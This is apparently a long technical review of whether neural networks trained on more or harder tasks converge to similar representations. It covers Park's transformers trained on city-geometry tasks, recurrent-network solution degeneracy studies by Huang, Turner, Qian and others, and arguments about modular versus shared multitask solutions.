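An earlier theorem does not assume that the two systems already match. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that see only part of their surroundings and rely on memory of what they have observed and done. Each test specifies a series of actions and a possible event, and the agent bets on whether the event will follow. The agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible.

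Suppose a door opens with probability 0.8 when the agent pushes it after one history, and 0.2 after another. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way on whether the door will open, and it wins half the time on average. An agent that remembered the difference would win 80% of the time, so the forgetful agent's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375. An agent whose regret approaches zero must therefore distinguish histories like these, if they come up often enough.

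Nayebi then compares two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests. If each agent's memory is minimal, meaning it makes only the distinctions that confident bets require, and the tests are rich enough to expose all of them, then the two memories sort the histories into the same groups. Each memory state in one agent therefore corresponds to exactly one in the other.

Agents with low regret cannot merge histories that they need to distinguish, and minimal agents do not distinguish any others. Only one grouping of histories meets both conditions, so most of the similarity comes from assuming minimality. Without that assumption, the agents still share every distinction needed for the tests, but each may also store anything else.

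Like the groupings of the four objects, this result leaves open where the memory states lie in space. The recoding that turns one memory into the other can be arbitrarily complicated, so the agents could still differ completely in which histories they place close together. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems give a much closer match, but they assume a linear match to begin with. Neither paper shows that two networks good at the same hard task must match linearly at any layer, though Vafidis and colleagues prove this for their yes-or-no questions.

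## Transformers trained on one, two and three map tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the multitask scaling hypothesis directly by training small transformers on different numbers of tasks about the positions of cities. Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one, even when the networks being compared had no task in common. This is the clearest experimental support for the hypothesis so far, although several things changed along with the number of tasks.

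### Seven tasks about 5,075 cities

Park placed 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants on a flat map, with longitude as the horizontal coordinate and latitude as the vertical one. Each city received a random identifier between 0 and 9999, which reveals nothing about its location. The networks saw only lines of text, not the coordinates. For example, `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769` gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree. There were seven tasks.

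| Task | What the network must work out | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | 769 |
| Triangle area | The area of the triangle that three cities form | 45823 |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form, in degrees | 97 |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | NE |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outer boundary of a group of others | FALSE |
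| Perimeter | The length of the boundary of a shape with cities at its corners | 2856 |
| Crossing | Whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others | TRUE |

The transformers had six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and they learned to predict each line one character at a time. Every training run covered 42 million lines, drawn from one million different lines per task. Park used three seeds for the main comparisons.

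Park represented each city by the activations at the last digit of its identifier and at the punctuation mark after it, a total of 256 numbers. Park then used linear CKA to compare two networks' tables of similarities between cities, leaving out cities whose identifiers start with zero because they formed separate clusters.

### Networks trained on one task

Six of the seven tasks could be learned alone, and for all six a linear readout recovered the cities' coordinates almost perfectly. This isn't very surprising, because the answers contain the layout of the cities. The distances between all pairs of cities fix the layout except for shifts, rotations and reflections. Angles also leave its size open, and triangle areas allow stretching it in one direction while squeezing it in the other. In each case, a linear map plus a shift turns any layout that fits the answers into any other. The data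 were also plentiful, since a million distance lines mention each city about 400 times on average.

The networks arranged this information in very different ways. When Park plotted the cities along the directions in which the activations varied most, networks trained on distance produced long threads and those trained on angle produced a sheet. The compass task produced separate clusters, and the "inside" task produced a diffuse cloud. Networks trained on the same task from different seeds could also differ considerably.

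At the fifth layer, linear CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, even excluding the crossing task. Networks trained on the distance task were the least similar to the others. As with the tetrahedra that all supported the same three tasks, a linear readout could recover the same information from each network, but the networks differed in which directions were prominent.

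In the runs that Park examined, the representations had more or less settled into these arrangements after about 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving for much longer. So whatever favoured threads for one task and a sheet for another did so before the networks were good at their tasks. Accuracy could still have played a part, since training might have changed an early arrangement that prevented a network from improving.

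The crossing task was the exception, since networks trained on it alone never got much beyond chance, and linear readouts failed to recover the coordinates from them. But networks did learn crossing when Park combined it with any one of the other tasks. Park suspects that the other task leads the network to represent the coordinates, which the network can then use for crossing.

This result counts against using the size of a solution set to predict what training will find. Crossing and distance together are harder than crossing alone by Cao and Yamins's definition, because every network that solves both also solves crossing. Yet training found solutions to the combined problem and none to crossing alone.

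The failed crossing networks had the same design as the others and processed the same identifiers, but their CKA with the other networks was close to zero. The successful networks' much higher scores are therefore unlikely to come mainly from their shared design or from patterns in the identifiers.

### Networks trained on two and three tasks

Park trained networks on seven selected pairs of tasks, with three seeds for each pair. At the fifth layer, the average CKA between networks trained on different pairs was always above 0.84. Some of those pairs had a task in common, which could explain part of the similarity, so the main comparison included only networks with no shared task. Average CKA rose sharply from one task to two, then levelled off at about 0.85 in layers four to six, but in layer three it was still rising at three tasks. The comparison stops at three because there are only seven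 tasks, so two networks trained on four each must share at least one.

As a further check, Park used a single seed to train a network on each of the 21 possible pairs and 35 possible triples of tasks. The pattern was the same when comparing networks with no task in common, which gave 105 comparisons for pairs and 70 for triples.

Networks trained on the same tasks from different seeds also became more alike as Park added tasks. For the selected pairs, average CKA was at least 0.89. This comparison bears more directly on dispersion than the comparison between networks trained on different tasks. Networks with no task in common, at 0.85, were nearly as similar as networks that differed only in their seeds, so the choice of tasks had little effect once each network was trained on two.

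The single-task networks were also accurate at their own tasks (apart from crossing), so Park wasn't comparing good networks with bad ones.

When a network was trained on all seven tasks, plotting its activations along the directions of greatest variance produced a recognisable map of the world, without any fitting to the coordinates. Recovering the map from single-task networks usually required a linear readout.

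Most of the increase in similarity came with the second task. This is compatible with the multitask scaling hypothesis, which doesn't specify how quickly adding tasks should narrow the set of possible solutions. Two tasks may leave so few solutions that a third can rule out few more. But similarity would also jump and then plateau if adding the second task changed something else that mattered, such as the variety of the training data.

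### More tasks or more data

Each task had its own million lines, so a network trained on one task went through the same million lines 42 times, a network trained on two went through two million different lines 21 times, and a network trained on three went through three million 14 times. Park concludes that the diversity of tasks, not just the quantity of data, produces the alignment. The design rules out longer training as the explanation, because every run covered the same total number of lines, but it doesn't rule out the number of different lines.

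Huh and colleagues might not object, since they treat each new training example as a constraint, just like a new task. But then the experiment would support their claim about data without testing their claim about tasks.

A simple control would be to train networks on two million different lines of angle questions, or two million of compass questions, while keeping the total at 42 million, and see whether they are any more alike than before. Giving two-task networks only half a million lines per task would also test this. I would guess that the number of tasks matters more than the number of different lines, because 400 mentions of a city are far more than a network needs to locate it. But repeating lines 42 times could encourage a network to memorise answers, and that could affect the representation too.

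### Tasks that share two coordinates

All seven puzzles in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* depend on the same two coordinates, though the accompanying summary for general readers describes the networks' maps as converging even for puzzles with nothing in common. The shared coordinates make this a favourable case for convergence, much like Vafidis and colleagues' theorem, in which networks trained on tasks that span the same hidden variables must represent all of those variables.

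A more demanding version would give each of the 5,075 cities further attributes, such as rainfall and average income, and train some networks on questions about position and others on questions about those attributes. Park's results give no reason to expect the two groups of networks to arrange the cities alike, unless the attributes happened to follow geography.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) provides some evidence from tasks that have less in common. Meng, Yang and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$, with $n$ between 2 and 30. Each task was to report one property of the list, such as its number of descents or fixed points. The list [3, 1, 4, 2] has two descents, because two entries are immediately followed by a smaller one, and no fixed points, because no number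 is in its own position.

Networks trained on single properties had very low similarity. Their mean linear CKA was 0.14 when the two properties were directly related mathematically and 0.09 when the researchers had specified no such relation. In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues trained each network on four properties and compared networks that shared none. Mean CKA was 0.29 when no property in one set was related to a property in the other. Similarity therefore seems to increase with the number of tasks here too, but with four tasks it was still far below what Park's networks reached with two.

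The likely reason is that a list of 30 numbers can't be reduced to two coordinates, and different properties depend on different features of the list. Descents depend on which entries are neighbours. The length of the longest cycle depends on the paths you follow by starting at a position, going to the position given by the number there, and repeating until you return to the start.

Linear readouts support this explanation. Meng and colleagues tested how well a readout could recover properties a network hadn't been trained on. The average $R^2$ was 0.21 for networks trained on one property, about the same as for an untrained network, and only 0.30 for networks trained on sixteen. In Park's experiment, by contrast, each successful single-task network already represented the coordinates that determine the answers to all the other tasks.

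The low scores may have another cause. Meng and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same however many tasks there were, so networks with more tasks had less practice at each. They note that this affects how well the networks learn them. In a companion experiment on whole numbers, accuracy at addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen. The Anna Karenina argument applies only to competent networks, so a fair comparison with Park would need networks that had mastered every task.

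Meng and colleagues tested whether networks become more alike when more of their tasks are related, by varying how many properties in one set of four had a related property in the other. Mean CKA was 0.29 with no related pairs, 0.28 with one, 0.27 with two and 0.36 with four. CKA rose at every step in only one of the 12 individual comparisons.

The single-property networks gave a clearer result. A permutation has as many recoils as its inverse, the permutation that undoes it, has descents. When the researchers gave a permutation to the descents network and its inverse to the recoils network, CKA was higher than when both networks received the same permutation. For each of the eight related pairs of properties, CKA was higher with the transformation that connects the two properties than with no transformation or a wrong one. Two networks can therefore be more alike than a comparison on identical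 inputs shows, if they process different versions of the input in similar ways.

### Whether the second task excluded anything

The second task may have made the networks more alike without ruling out any representations. A workshop version of Park's work, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world, and that training on several tasks amplifies this map until it dominates the directions of greatest variance.

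Linear CKA rewards amplification of this kind, because it weights each direction by its variance. In an invented example, each of two networks has two directions that hold the coordinates and eighteen other directions that are unrelated to anything in the other network. The other directions have variance 1, and the directions with the coordinates have variance $v$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2v^2}{2v^2 + 18}$$

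Raising $v$ from 3 to 7 raises CKA from 0.5 to 0.84, which is about as large as the difference between Park's least similar single-task networks and the two-task networks. Yet the eighteen other directions remain just as unrelated, and a linear readout could recover the coordinates perfectly at either value. A linear fit of one whole representation from the other would account for 25% of the variance when $v$ is 3 and still only 44% when $v$ is 7.

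Amplification could therefore explain much of Park's result even if the second task rules nothing out. This would also fit Johnston and Fusi's account, in which training strengthens whatever part of a representation resembles the required answers. Several tasks that all depend on position would strengthen position more than one does, so the idiosyncratic parts would make up a smaller share of the representation.

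Rescaling every direction to the same variance before computing CKA would help to show how much of the rise is due to amplification. In the invented example, the rescaled score is 0.1 both before and after amplification. If the score stayed flat in Park's networks, that would suggest that tasks mainly changed how prominent a shared map was. If it rose, the rest of the representation must have become more alike too, or taken up fewer directions. Rescaling also magnifies directions that contain only noise, so one would have to drop those with the least variance first.

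That still wouldn't settle whether the second task excludes the single-task representations. The layers after the fifth can do only limited computation, and they might not be able to answer a second kind of question accurately from a faint map. If they can't, the tasks require amplification, and the argument from exclusion would be right.

The most informative control would be to take a network trained only on angle, freeze the layers that produce its representation of the cities, and train the remaining layers on perimeter. If they learn perimeter as well as a network trained on both tasks does, the angle network's representation can support both tasks, so adding the second task didn't exclude it. The greater similarity of two-task networks would then reflect which representations training tends to produce. If the later layers fail however long they are trained, that would be good evidence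 that the second task does exclude the representation, though the training might still be at fault, as the crossing task shows.

I expect many of the single-task representations would pass, given how accurately a linear readout recovers the coordinates from them. The distance networks seem most likely to fail, because their representations differ most from the others.

Park lists further limits. The networks were small, had the same architecture, and worked with the same kind of input. The experiment therefore can't show that different designs converge, or that a network trained on pictures should resemble one trained on text.

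### Adding cities to a trained network

All these comparisons use cities that the networks were trained on. Park also tested whether the network trained on all seven tasks could add new cities to its map. Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network (trained it further, with smaller adjustments) on 100,000 lines that each mentioned at least one of them. Park also included some of the original lines so that fine-tuning wouldn't erase what the network had learned.

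In the first set of experiments, the new lines all came from one task. After learning about Atlantis from angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent. After learning about it from distances, the network could use the new cities only for distances. The distance lines contained enough information to locate the new cities, because a city's position is determined by its distances to three known cities that aren't in a straight line. The network learned to give the right distances without representing the new cities in a way it could use for other tasks.

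Park then fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks. One would expect a network that learns from two tasks to do at least as well as one that learns from the better of the two alone:

$$\text{improvement from } j \text{ and } k = \max(\text{improvement from } j,\ \text{improvement from } k)$$

Some pairs consistently did worse than this, and all of them included the distance task. Adding distance lines to useful lines from another task made the network worse at using the new cities.

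To see what went wrong in the representations, Park fitted a linear readout of the coordinates on 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distance. In an example with angle and compass, the Atlantis cities lay on the same surface as the original ones, but with distance and perimeter they lay off it.

The location of Atlantis didn't cause the problem, because a network that had the new cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others. The network's small size probably wasn't the cause either, because a network twice as wide, with about four times as many weights, had the same trouble with distance.

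Park calls a task divergent if networks trained on it alone have low CKA with networks trained on other tasks. The distance task is the clear example. Park proposes that gradient descent on such a task stores new cities in directions that the shared map doesn't use, even though the network uses that map to answer questions about old cities. CKA between single-task networks partly predicted how well new cities learned through one task would transfer to another.

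Park describes this only as a correlation. The strongest results depend on a single divergent task, distance, and some other feature of that task might be responsible. The information in the task can't be the whole explanation, since a perimeter is a sum of distances and the perimeter task wasn't divergent. The number of cities in each question might matter, or how a transformer of this design computes a single distance.

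For the Anna Karenina argument, the experiment separates similarity in how models represent known cities from similarity in how they learn new ones. The tasks a network already performs can force the first kind of similarity, but they don't determine how its weights will respond to new examples. Two networks could have almost identical maps of the old cities and put the same new city in different places. Park didn't compare networks in this way, but one could easily do so by fine-tuning two closely aligned networks on the same lines about Atlantis, then measuring their alignment on the new cities alone.

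## Recurrent networks trained on harder tasks

Three seeds, as in Park's main comparisons, aren't many for judging how varied the solutions to a task are. Researchers who study recurrent networks can use far more, because these networks are small and cheap to train. A recurrent network's state is a list of activations that it updates with each new input. In the simplest design the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

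where $h_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The recurrent weights $W_h$ determine how each state affects the next, and a linear readout turns the state into an output.

A network's dynamics are the way its state changes over time. Some states, called fixed points, stay the same from one step to the next, so a network can use them to store a memory. Other states form a repeating loop, or limit cycle, which a network can use to keep a rhythm. When a network has only a hundred or so units, it is practical to start it in any state, switch off the input and follow how the state changes. Researchers can therefore compare how two networks work as well as which activations they produce.

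### Fifty networks for each level of difficulty

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds for each condition.

| Task | What the network must do | How the task became harder |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Report the last nonzero signal on each input channel | More channels |
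| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was stronger | More channels, a longer delay between pulses, or a second output for the size of the difference |
| Sine wave | Produce a wave at the frequency that the input specifies | More channels |
| Path integration | Track a position from direction and speed | Three dimensions instead of two |

Adding the second output makes the task harder in exactly Cao and Yamins's sense, since any network that outputs the sign and size of a difference also outputs its sign. All the networks in these comparisons had 128 units, which matters because Yamins and Nayebi state the contravariance principle for networks of a fixed size. Training stopped soon after the error fell below a threshold for each task, so networks trained on easy and hard versions ended up with similar errors.

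Huang and colleagues measured how similar the networks were in three ways, including by behaviour and by weights. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on trials with twice the length or twice the delay used in training, and measured how much the errors varied between networks. To compare weights, they reordered one network's units to match another's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weights.

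For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from recent ones. If the matrices $A_X$ and $A_Y$ are two networks' rules, the distance between them is

$$\min_C \lVert A_X - C A_Y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection.

As the tasks became harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike in all four, and their errors on longer trials varied less, but their weights became less alike. A longer delay and a second output had the same effects as extra channels. The trends for dynamics and weights also held for networks that predicted a chaotic system, and for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a more elaborate design, trained on sine waves.

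Huang and colleagues compared two samples of activity from the same network to estimate the DSA distance that chance alone would produce. These baseline distances were about a tenth of those between networks, so the differences between networks are real. But the baseline also tended to fall as tasks became harder, and in path integration it roughly halved. The baseline is too small to explain the trend by itself, but DSA might give smaller distances for harder tasks in general. Dividing each distance by its baseline would help check this.

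### Similar dynamics with different representations

Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' representations, by applying CCA to the directions in which each network's activations vary most, and found no consistent trend with task difficulty. They don't consider this surprising, because a recurrent network computes through changes of state, and two networks with similar dynamics can arrange their states differently. But the Anna Karenina argument is about representations, so the experiment supports it less directly than the trend in dynamics suggests.

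DSA and CCA can disagree. Suppose the states of two networks move around a circle at the same speed, but each input starts them at unrelated points on the circle. The same linear rule describes both networks, so the DSA distance is zero. But one network's position on a given trial gives no information about the other's, so CCA finds no match. DSA doesn't test whether two networks assign the same input to corresponding states.

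### Why the weights grow apart

Huang and colleagues conclude that their results validate the contravariance principle. That conclusion seems fair for dynamics and behaviour, but Cao and Yamins define dispersion in terms of parameter settings, and the trained networks' parameters differed more from one another on harder tasks.

The two trends can coexist because many different weights produce the same dynamics. A network with 128 units has 16,384 weights in its recurrent matrix $W_h$. If its states vary in only ten directions, the task constrains what $W_h$ does to those ten directions. Changing what it does to the other 118 has no effect, so about 92% of the degrees of freedom in $W_h$ are unconstrained.

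This explains how the weights can differ, but not why they differ more on harder tasks, which probably use more directions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder tasks making training move the weights further. If a network's random starting features are nearly good enough, it can learn through small adjustments (lazy learning). Otherwise it has to reshape its features (feature learning). The weights did move further on harder tasks, and networks that move further from different starting points can end up further apart.

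To test this, Huang and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning while keeping the task the same. They divided the network's output by a constant, so the network had to change its internal activity more to produce the same answers. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike, just as harder tasks did. Both trends can therefore occur without the task ruling out any more solutions.

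Feature learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because it had the opposite effect on behaviour. Errors on longer trials varied more when feature learning was stronger. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks overfitted, or adapted too closely to the training trials.

### Larger networks and simpler weights

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the networks and added two kinds of regularisation, which are penalties on the weights during training. One favours recurrent weights that act in only a few independent directions, and the other pushes individual weights towards zero.

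| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network (64, 128 or 256 units) | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Stronger regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The comparison of sizes held feature learning roughly constant, because larger networks otherwise tend to learn more lazily. A finer comparison on the three-channel flip-flop task, with 12 sizes from 32 to 512 units, showed the same trends for dynamics and weights. When feature learning was not held constant, larger networks trained on the flip-flop task had dynamics less similar to one another.

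Larger networks have at least as many solutions available as smaller ones, so ruling out solutions can't easily explain the effect of size. Training must lead larger networks to a less varied selection of the available solutions, which fits Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis better than it fits Cao and Yamins's advice to use small networks.

In a summary for general readers under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) write that for a hard problem "there are fewer ways to solve it successfully." This may well be true, but the experiment examined only the solutions that training found, so it can't show that fewer exist.

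### Several ways to solve one task

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found that recurrent networks trained on the same task can work in quite different ways. They trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. The networks had 20 to 50 units and differed mainly in their random starting weights. The researchers followed each network's state well beyond the end of a normal trial, then condensed its possible paths into a small diagram. They counted networks with the same diagram as the same type of solution.

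In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after the same interval. Some networks timed both intervals along a single path through their states. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest possible interval, and the second moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. If the second pulse never came, these networks eventually produced an output anyway. Others timed the two intervals in separate regions of state space, and some of these cycled through a loop of states while they waited for the second pulse.

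Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks on this task, and four types accounted for 88% on a task that required comparing two intervals. For delayed discrimination, the eight most common types covered only 69%. Some of those networks stored the first pulse by settling near a fixed point, while others used an oscillation.

These tasks were fairly easy by the contravariance standard. Each required one short output at the end of a trial, and networks with as few as 20 units could learn them. In the delayed discrimination task, networks received a single input channel and only had to report which pulse was stronger, much like the easiest version in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Turner and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the principle. Some of the differences between networks were also in what they did outside the training conditions, which the task did not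 specify. For example, the two most common solutions for reproducing intervals had similar dynamics until after the output pulse.

The design of the network mattered too. The most common solution among GRUs that reproduced intervals didn't occur in any of the 400 simpler networks. Studying only the simpler networks would have made the range of solutions look narrower than it is.

Even tiny networks can solve the same task in different ways. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 networks, each with two units and four weights, to move from a starting state to a target state by a set time. Some settled at a fixed point near the target, some went into a limit cycle, and others passed through the target and then decayed to zero. The task was very easy, however, since it specified the state at only one moment after the start.

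Turner and colleagues also examined context-dependent integration, in which a cue indicates which of two noisy signals to add up. The networks differed in degree but all used essentially the same mechanism. Turner and colleagues conjecture that this task leaves networks less freedom because they must give a correct running total at every step. The Anna Karenina argument would predict this result if each step's output counts as a separate requirement.

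### The size of the readout weights

Likeness can also depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the task. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, start from the equation for a linear output:

$$z = \rho\, \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert$ is the size of the readout weights, $\lVert h \rVert$ is the size of the state, and $\rho$ measures how closely their directions match. Suppose the output must be 1 and the state has size 10. If the readout weights have size 0.1, $\rho$ must be 1, so the network's activity has to point in the same direction as the weights. If the weights have size 10, $\rho$ only needs to be 0.01, so nearly all the activity can lie in other directions.

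Schuessler and colleagues call these two regimes aligned and oblique. They trained networks to produce either a clockwise or an anticlockwise rotation on cue. In an aligned network, the two directions in which activity varied most reconstructed 99% of the variance in the output. In an oblique network they reconstructed only 0.5%, and a good reconstruction required eight directions. The main activity of the oblique network rotated the same way for both outputs.

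Across five tasks, with five networks in each regime, oblique networks differed more from one another than aligned ones did. The setups for the two regimes differed only in the size of the initial readout weights. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for feature learning, because dividing the output by a constant has much the same effect as shrinking the readout weights.

These tasks were also simple, and Schuessler and colleagues didn't vary their difficulty. Harder tasks might make oblique networks more alike, but a task that constrains only the output can leave the most prominent activity free to vary. Measures such as linear CKA, which give the most weight to prominent activity, would then mostly compare activity that the task doesn't constrain.

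### Four rhythms on cue

Networks trained on a harder task can share one part of their solution and differ in another. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms. The last cue determined whether a network's average activity had to oscillate in the theta (4–7 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (14–29 Hz) or gamma (30–50 Hz) band. Each unit also learned a time constant, which determines how quickly it responds to changes in its input.

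By Cao and Yamins's definition, producing all four rhythms is harder than producing any one of them. But the task is easy in other ways, because any frequency within the band and any strength of oscillation will do.

The networks consistently relied on fast units for the fastest rhythms, because slow units respond weakly to fast inputs. In the gamma band, the correlation between a unit's time constant and the strength of its oscillation averaged −0.82 and varied little between networks. When Yamaguti and Nakamura stopped the fastest 10% of units from oscillating, beta and gamma power typically fell to zero. A unit with a time constant of 50 milliseconds responds to a 5 Hz input at about 54% of full strength but to a 40 Hz input at only 8%, so solutions that rely on slow units for gamma are at a severe disadvantage.

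Nothing similar determines whether beta and gamma use the same fast units. The correlation between the units' oscillation strengths in the two rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92 across the 20 networks. Some networks used partly different units for each rhythm. In one that mostly used the same units, a shift in average activity across the whole network changed the frequency. Units' participation in the theta rhythm was usually only weakly related to their participation in beta and gamma.

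### Solutions that ordinary training misses

All these studies examine the solutions that training happens to find. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, searched for others. They trained a reference network in the ordinary way, then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty whenever a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the second network's. They penalized a third network in the same way if its activity could predict that of either of the first two.

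The penalty ignored the activity that directly produces the output, because two accurate networks have to share that. It applied to how well a network's activity predicted the reference's, and this direction matters because a network containing a copy of the reference's solution would predict the reference perfectly, even with large amounts of irrelevant activity added. If the penalty had been on linear CKA, a network could have kept such a copy and avoided the penalty, since enough irrelevant activity would bring CKA close to zero.

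Qian and Pehlevan applied the method to context-dependent integration, a three-channel flip-flop and a task that required remembering an angle. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, with ten seeds at each of four starting-weight scales. The ordinary networks used the same standard mechanism on each task. On integration and the flip-flop, a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly.

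An ordinary flip-flop network stores its eight possible memories as eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. The first penalised network had no stable fixed points for these memories and relied on oscillations instead. Qian and Pehlevan also found alternatives for context-dependent integration, the task on which Turner and colleagues saw little variety. In the first of these, a linear readout could no longer reliably identify the cue, but a nonlinear one could.

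Forty independently trained networks can therefore agree even though the task permits other solutions. Much of their likeness comes from training, but anyone who saw only the ordinary networks might conclude that the task forces them to be alike. Any likeness among Huang and colleagues' 50 networks per condition may also come partly from training.

Ordinary networks typically performed slightly better than the alternatives on trials like those in training, and the alternative flip-flop networks made slight errors in their output. A stricter accuracy requirement might exclude some of these alternatives. But one alternative for remembering angles did significantly better than the ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory period was long.

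All three tasks were easy by the contravariance standard. Qian and Pehlevan suggest testing whether alternatives become harder to find when a network has several tasks, and Huang and colleagues' tasks would suit this well. Researchers could apply the penalty to flip-flop networks with more and more channels, require the same accuracy each time, and measure how different the alternatives can be. If even the most different solutions became more alike, that would be evidence that harder tasks reduce dispersion, and much stronger evidence than greater similarity among ordinary networks. If the alternatives stayed just as different, the trend Huang and colleagues found would mainly reflect how networks learn.

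## Modular solutions that keep tasks apart

The multitask scaling hypothesis depends on each new task restricting the representation used for the old ones. A network could avoid this by keeping its tasks apart. If it recognises faces with one group of units and reads text with another, learning to read doesn't affect how it recognises faces. Networks with modular solutions like this could be good at many tasks without becoming any more alike.

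### Counting the combinations

Suppose a network solves $N$ tasks with $N$ separate parts, and each part has $k$ equally good forms. The form of one part doesn't limit the form of any other, so there are $k^N$ combinations. With three forms per part, there are 3 solutions for one task, 9 for two and 59,049 for ten. If each network's forms are random, two networks have a 1 in 59,049 chance of matching in all ten parts.

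This is compatible with the set argument, in which an added task never enlarges the set of solutions. In a layer of fixed size, the units that will serve the tenth task can do anything until the network has to perform it. Adding the task limits those units to three forms, so the set shrinks. But the parts for the first nine tasks stay as varied as they were, and the Anna Karenina argument depends on them becoming more alike.

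The number of combinations exaggerates how different the networks are. On average, two networks match in a third of their parts, whether they have three parts or three hundred. Suppose that different forms of the same part have a linear CKA of 0.1, and that the parts carry unrelated information and contribute equally to the score. The expected linear CKA between two whole networks is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.1 = 0.4$$

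however many tasks they perform. Modular solutions therefore predict that alignment stays flat as networks learn more tasks, while the Anna Karenina argument predicts that it rises.

That calculation is for networks trained on the same tasks. Modular networks trained on entirely different tasks would have no parts in common. Park's map networks weren't modular in this sense, since networks that each learned two tasks were very similar even when they shared no task.

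A task may also be so hard that its part can take only one form. If every task is like this, $k$ is 1 and so is $k^N$. If nine tasks out of ten are this hard and the tenth allows five forms, there are five combinations, and any two networks match in at least nine parts. Modularity removes the pressure toward similarity that comes from breadth, but not the pressure that comes from the difficulty of each task. By Cao and Yamins's definition, ten easy tasks are together harder than one of them, but that kind of difficulty doesn't make the parts of a modular network any more alike.

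### The cost of separate parts

Separate parts may be too expensive. Suppose each one takes 100 units, while a shared core takes 250 units and needs a 20-unit readout for each task. The totals are:

| Number of tasks | Separate parts | Shared core and readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 270 |
| 3 | 300 | 310 |
| 4 | 400 | 330 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 650 |

Separate parts need slightly fewer units than sharing for three tasks, but sharing needs fewer for four or more. A network with 350 units can perform four tasks only by sharing. The shared core must support all four, which rules out cores that support only three, so the Anna Karenina argument applies again.

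Sharing a core across tasks makes networks alike only if the tasks together limit which cores can work. If three different cores could each support all the tasks, two networks would have the same core a third of the time, and their expected CKA would still be 0.4.

The argument that modular solutions need too many units is weaker when a network has units to spare. A network with 1,000 units has room for ten separate parts, so with ten tasks or fewer it can fit either a modular or a shared solution. Simplicity bias would then have to make training prefer the smaller, shared solution. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow stronger in bigger networks. But the number of tasks would no longer be enough to explain why models represent the world alike, and "simple" would have to mean "using few units", which may not be what training favours.

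Saving energy can even favour representing variables separately. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) study networks that save energy and whose activations, like neurons' firing rates, can't be negative. For linear networks of this kind, they derive exact conditions under which the best solution gives each variable its own units. Roughly, the variables must range freely enough for their extreme values to occur together.

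Sharing also saves fewer units when tasks have little in common. If each new task adds 90 units to the core as well as its 20-unit readout, sharing takes 110 units per task and never uses fewer units than separate parts. Many sets of tasks probably lie in between. For example, twenty tasks might fall into four families of five, each with its own core. The network would then need 1,400 units instead of 2,000, and it would be modular by family, with $k^4$ combinations instead of $k^{20}$.

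### Clusters in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks trained on many tasks seem to divide their work among groups of units. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks from animal experiments, such as remembering a direction, comparing two stimuli, or responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus. After training, the units formed clusters, each active in a subset of the tasks. Silencing one cluster mainly impaired performance on tasks that required an opposite response. Another cluster was active both when the network compared stimuli from memory and when it compared them directly. The clusters corresponded to steps shared by several tasks rather than to individual tasks.

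Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined how such clusters work, using 15 similar tasks. They found patterns of activity, which they call dynamical motifs, that each carry out one step of a computation. For example, a ring of fixed points can store any direction, because the network's state stays wherever on the ring the stimulus has moved it. The networks used the same ring for several tasks that required remembering a direction. They used a pair of fixed points for tasks that required remembering only which of two categories a stimulus belonged to.

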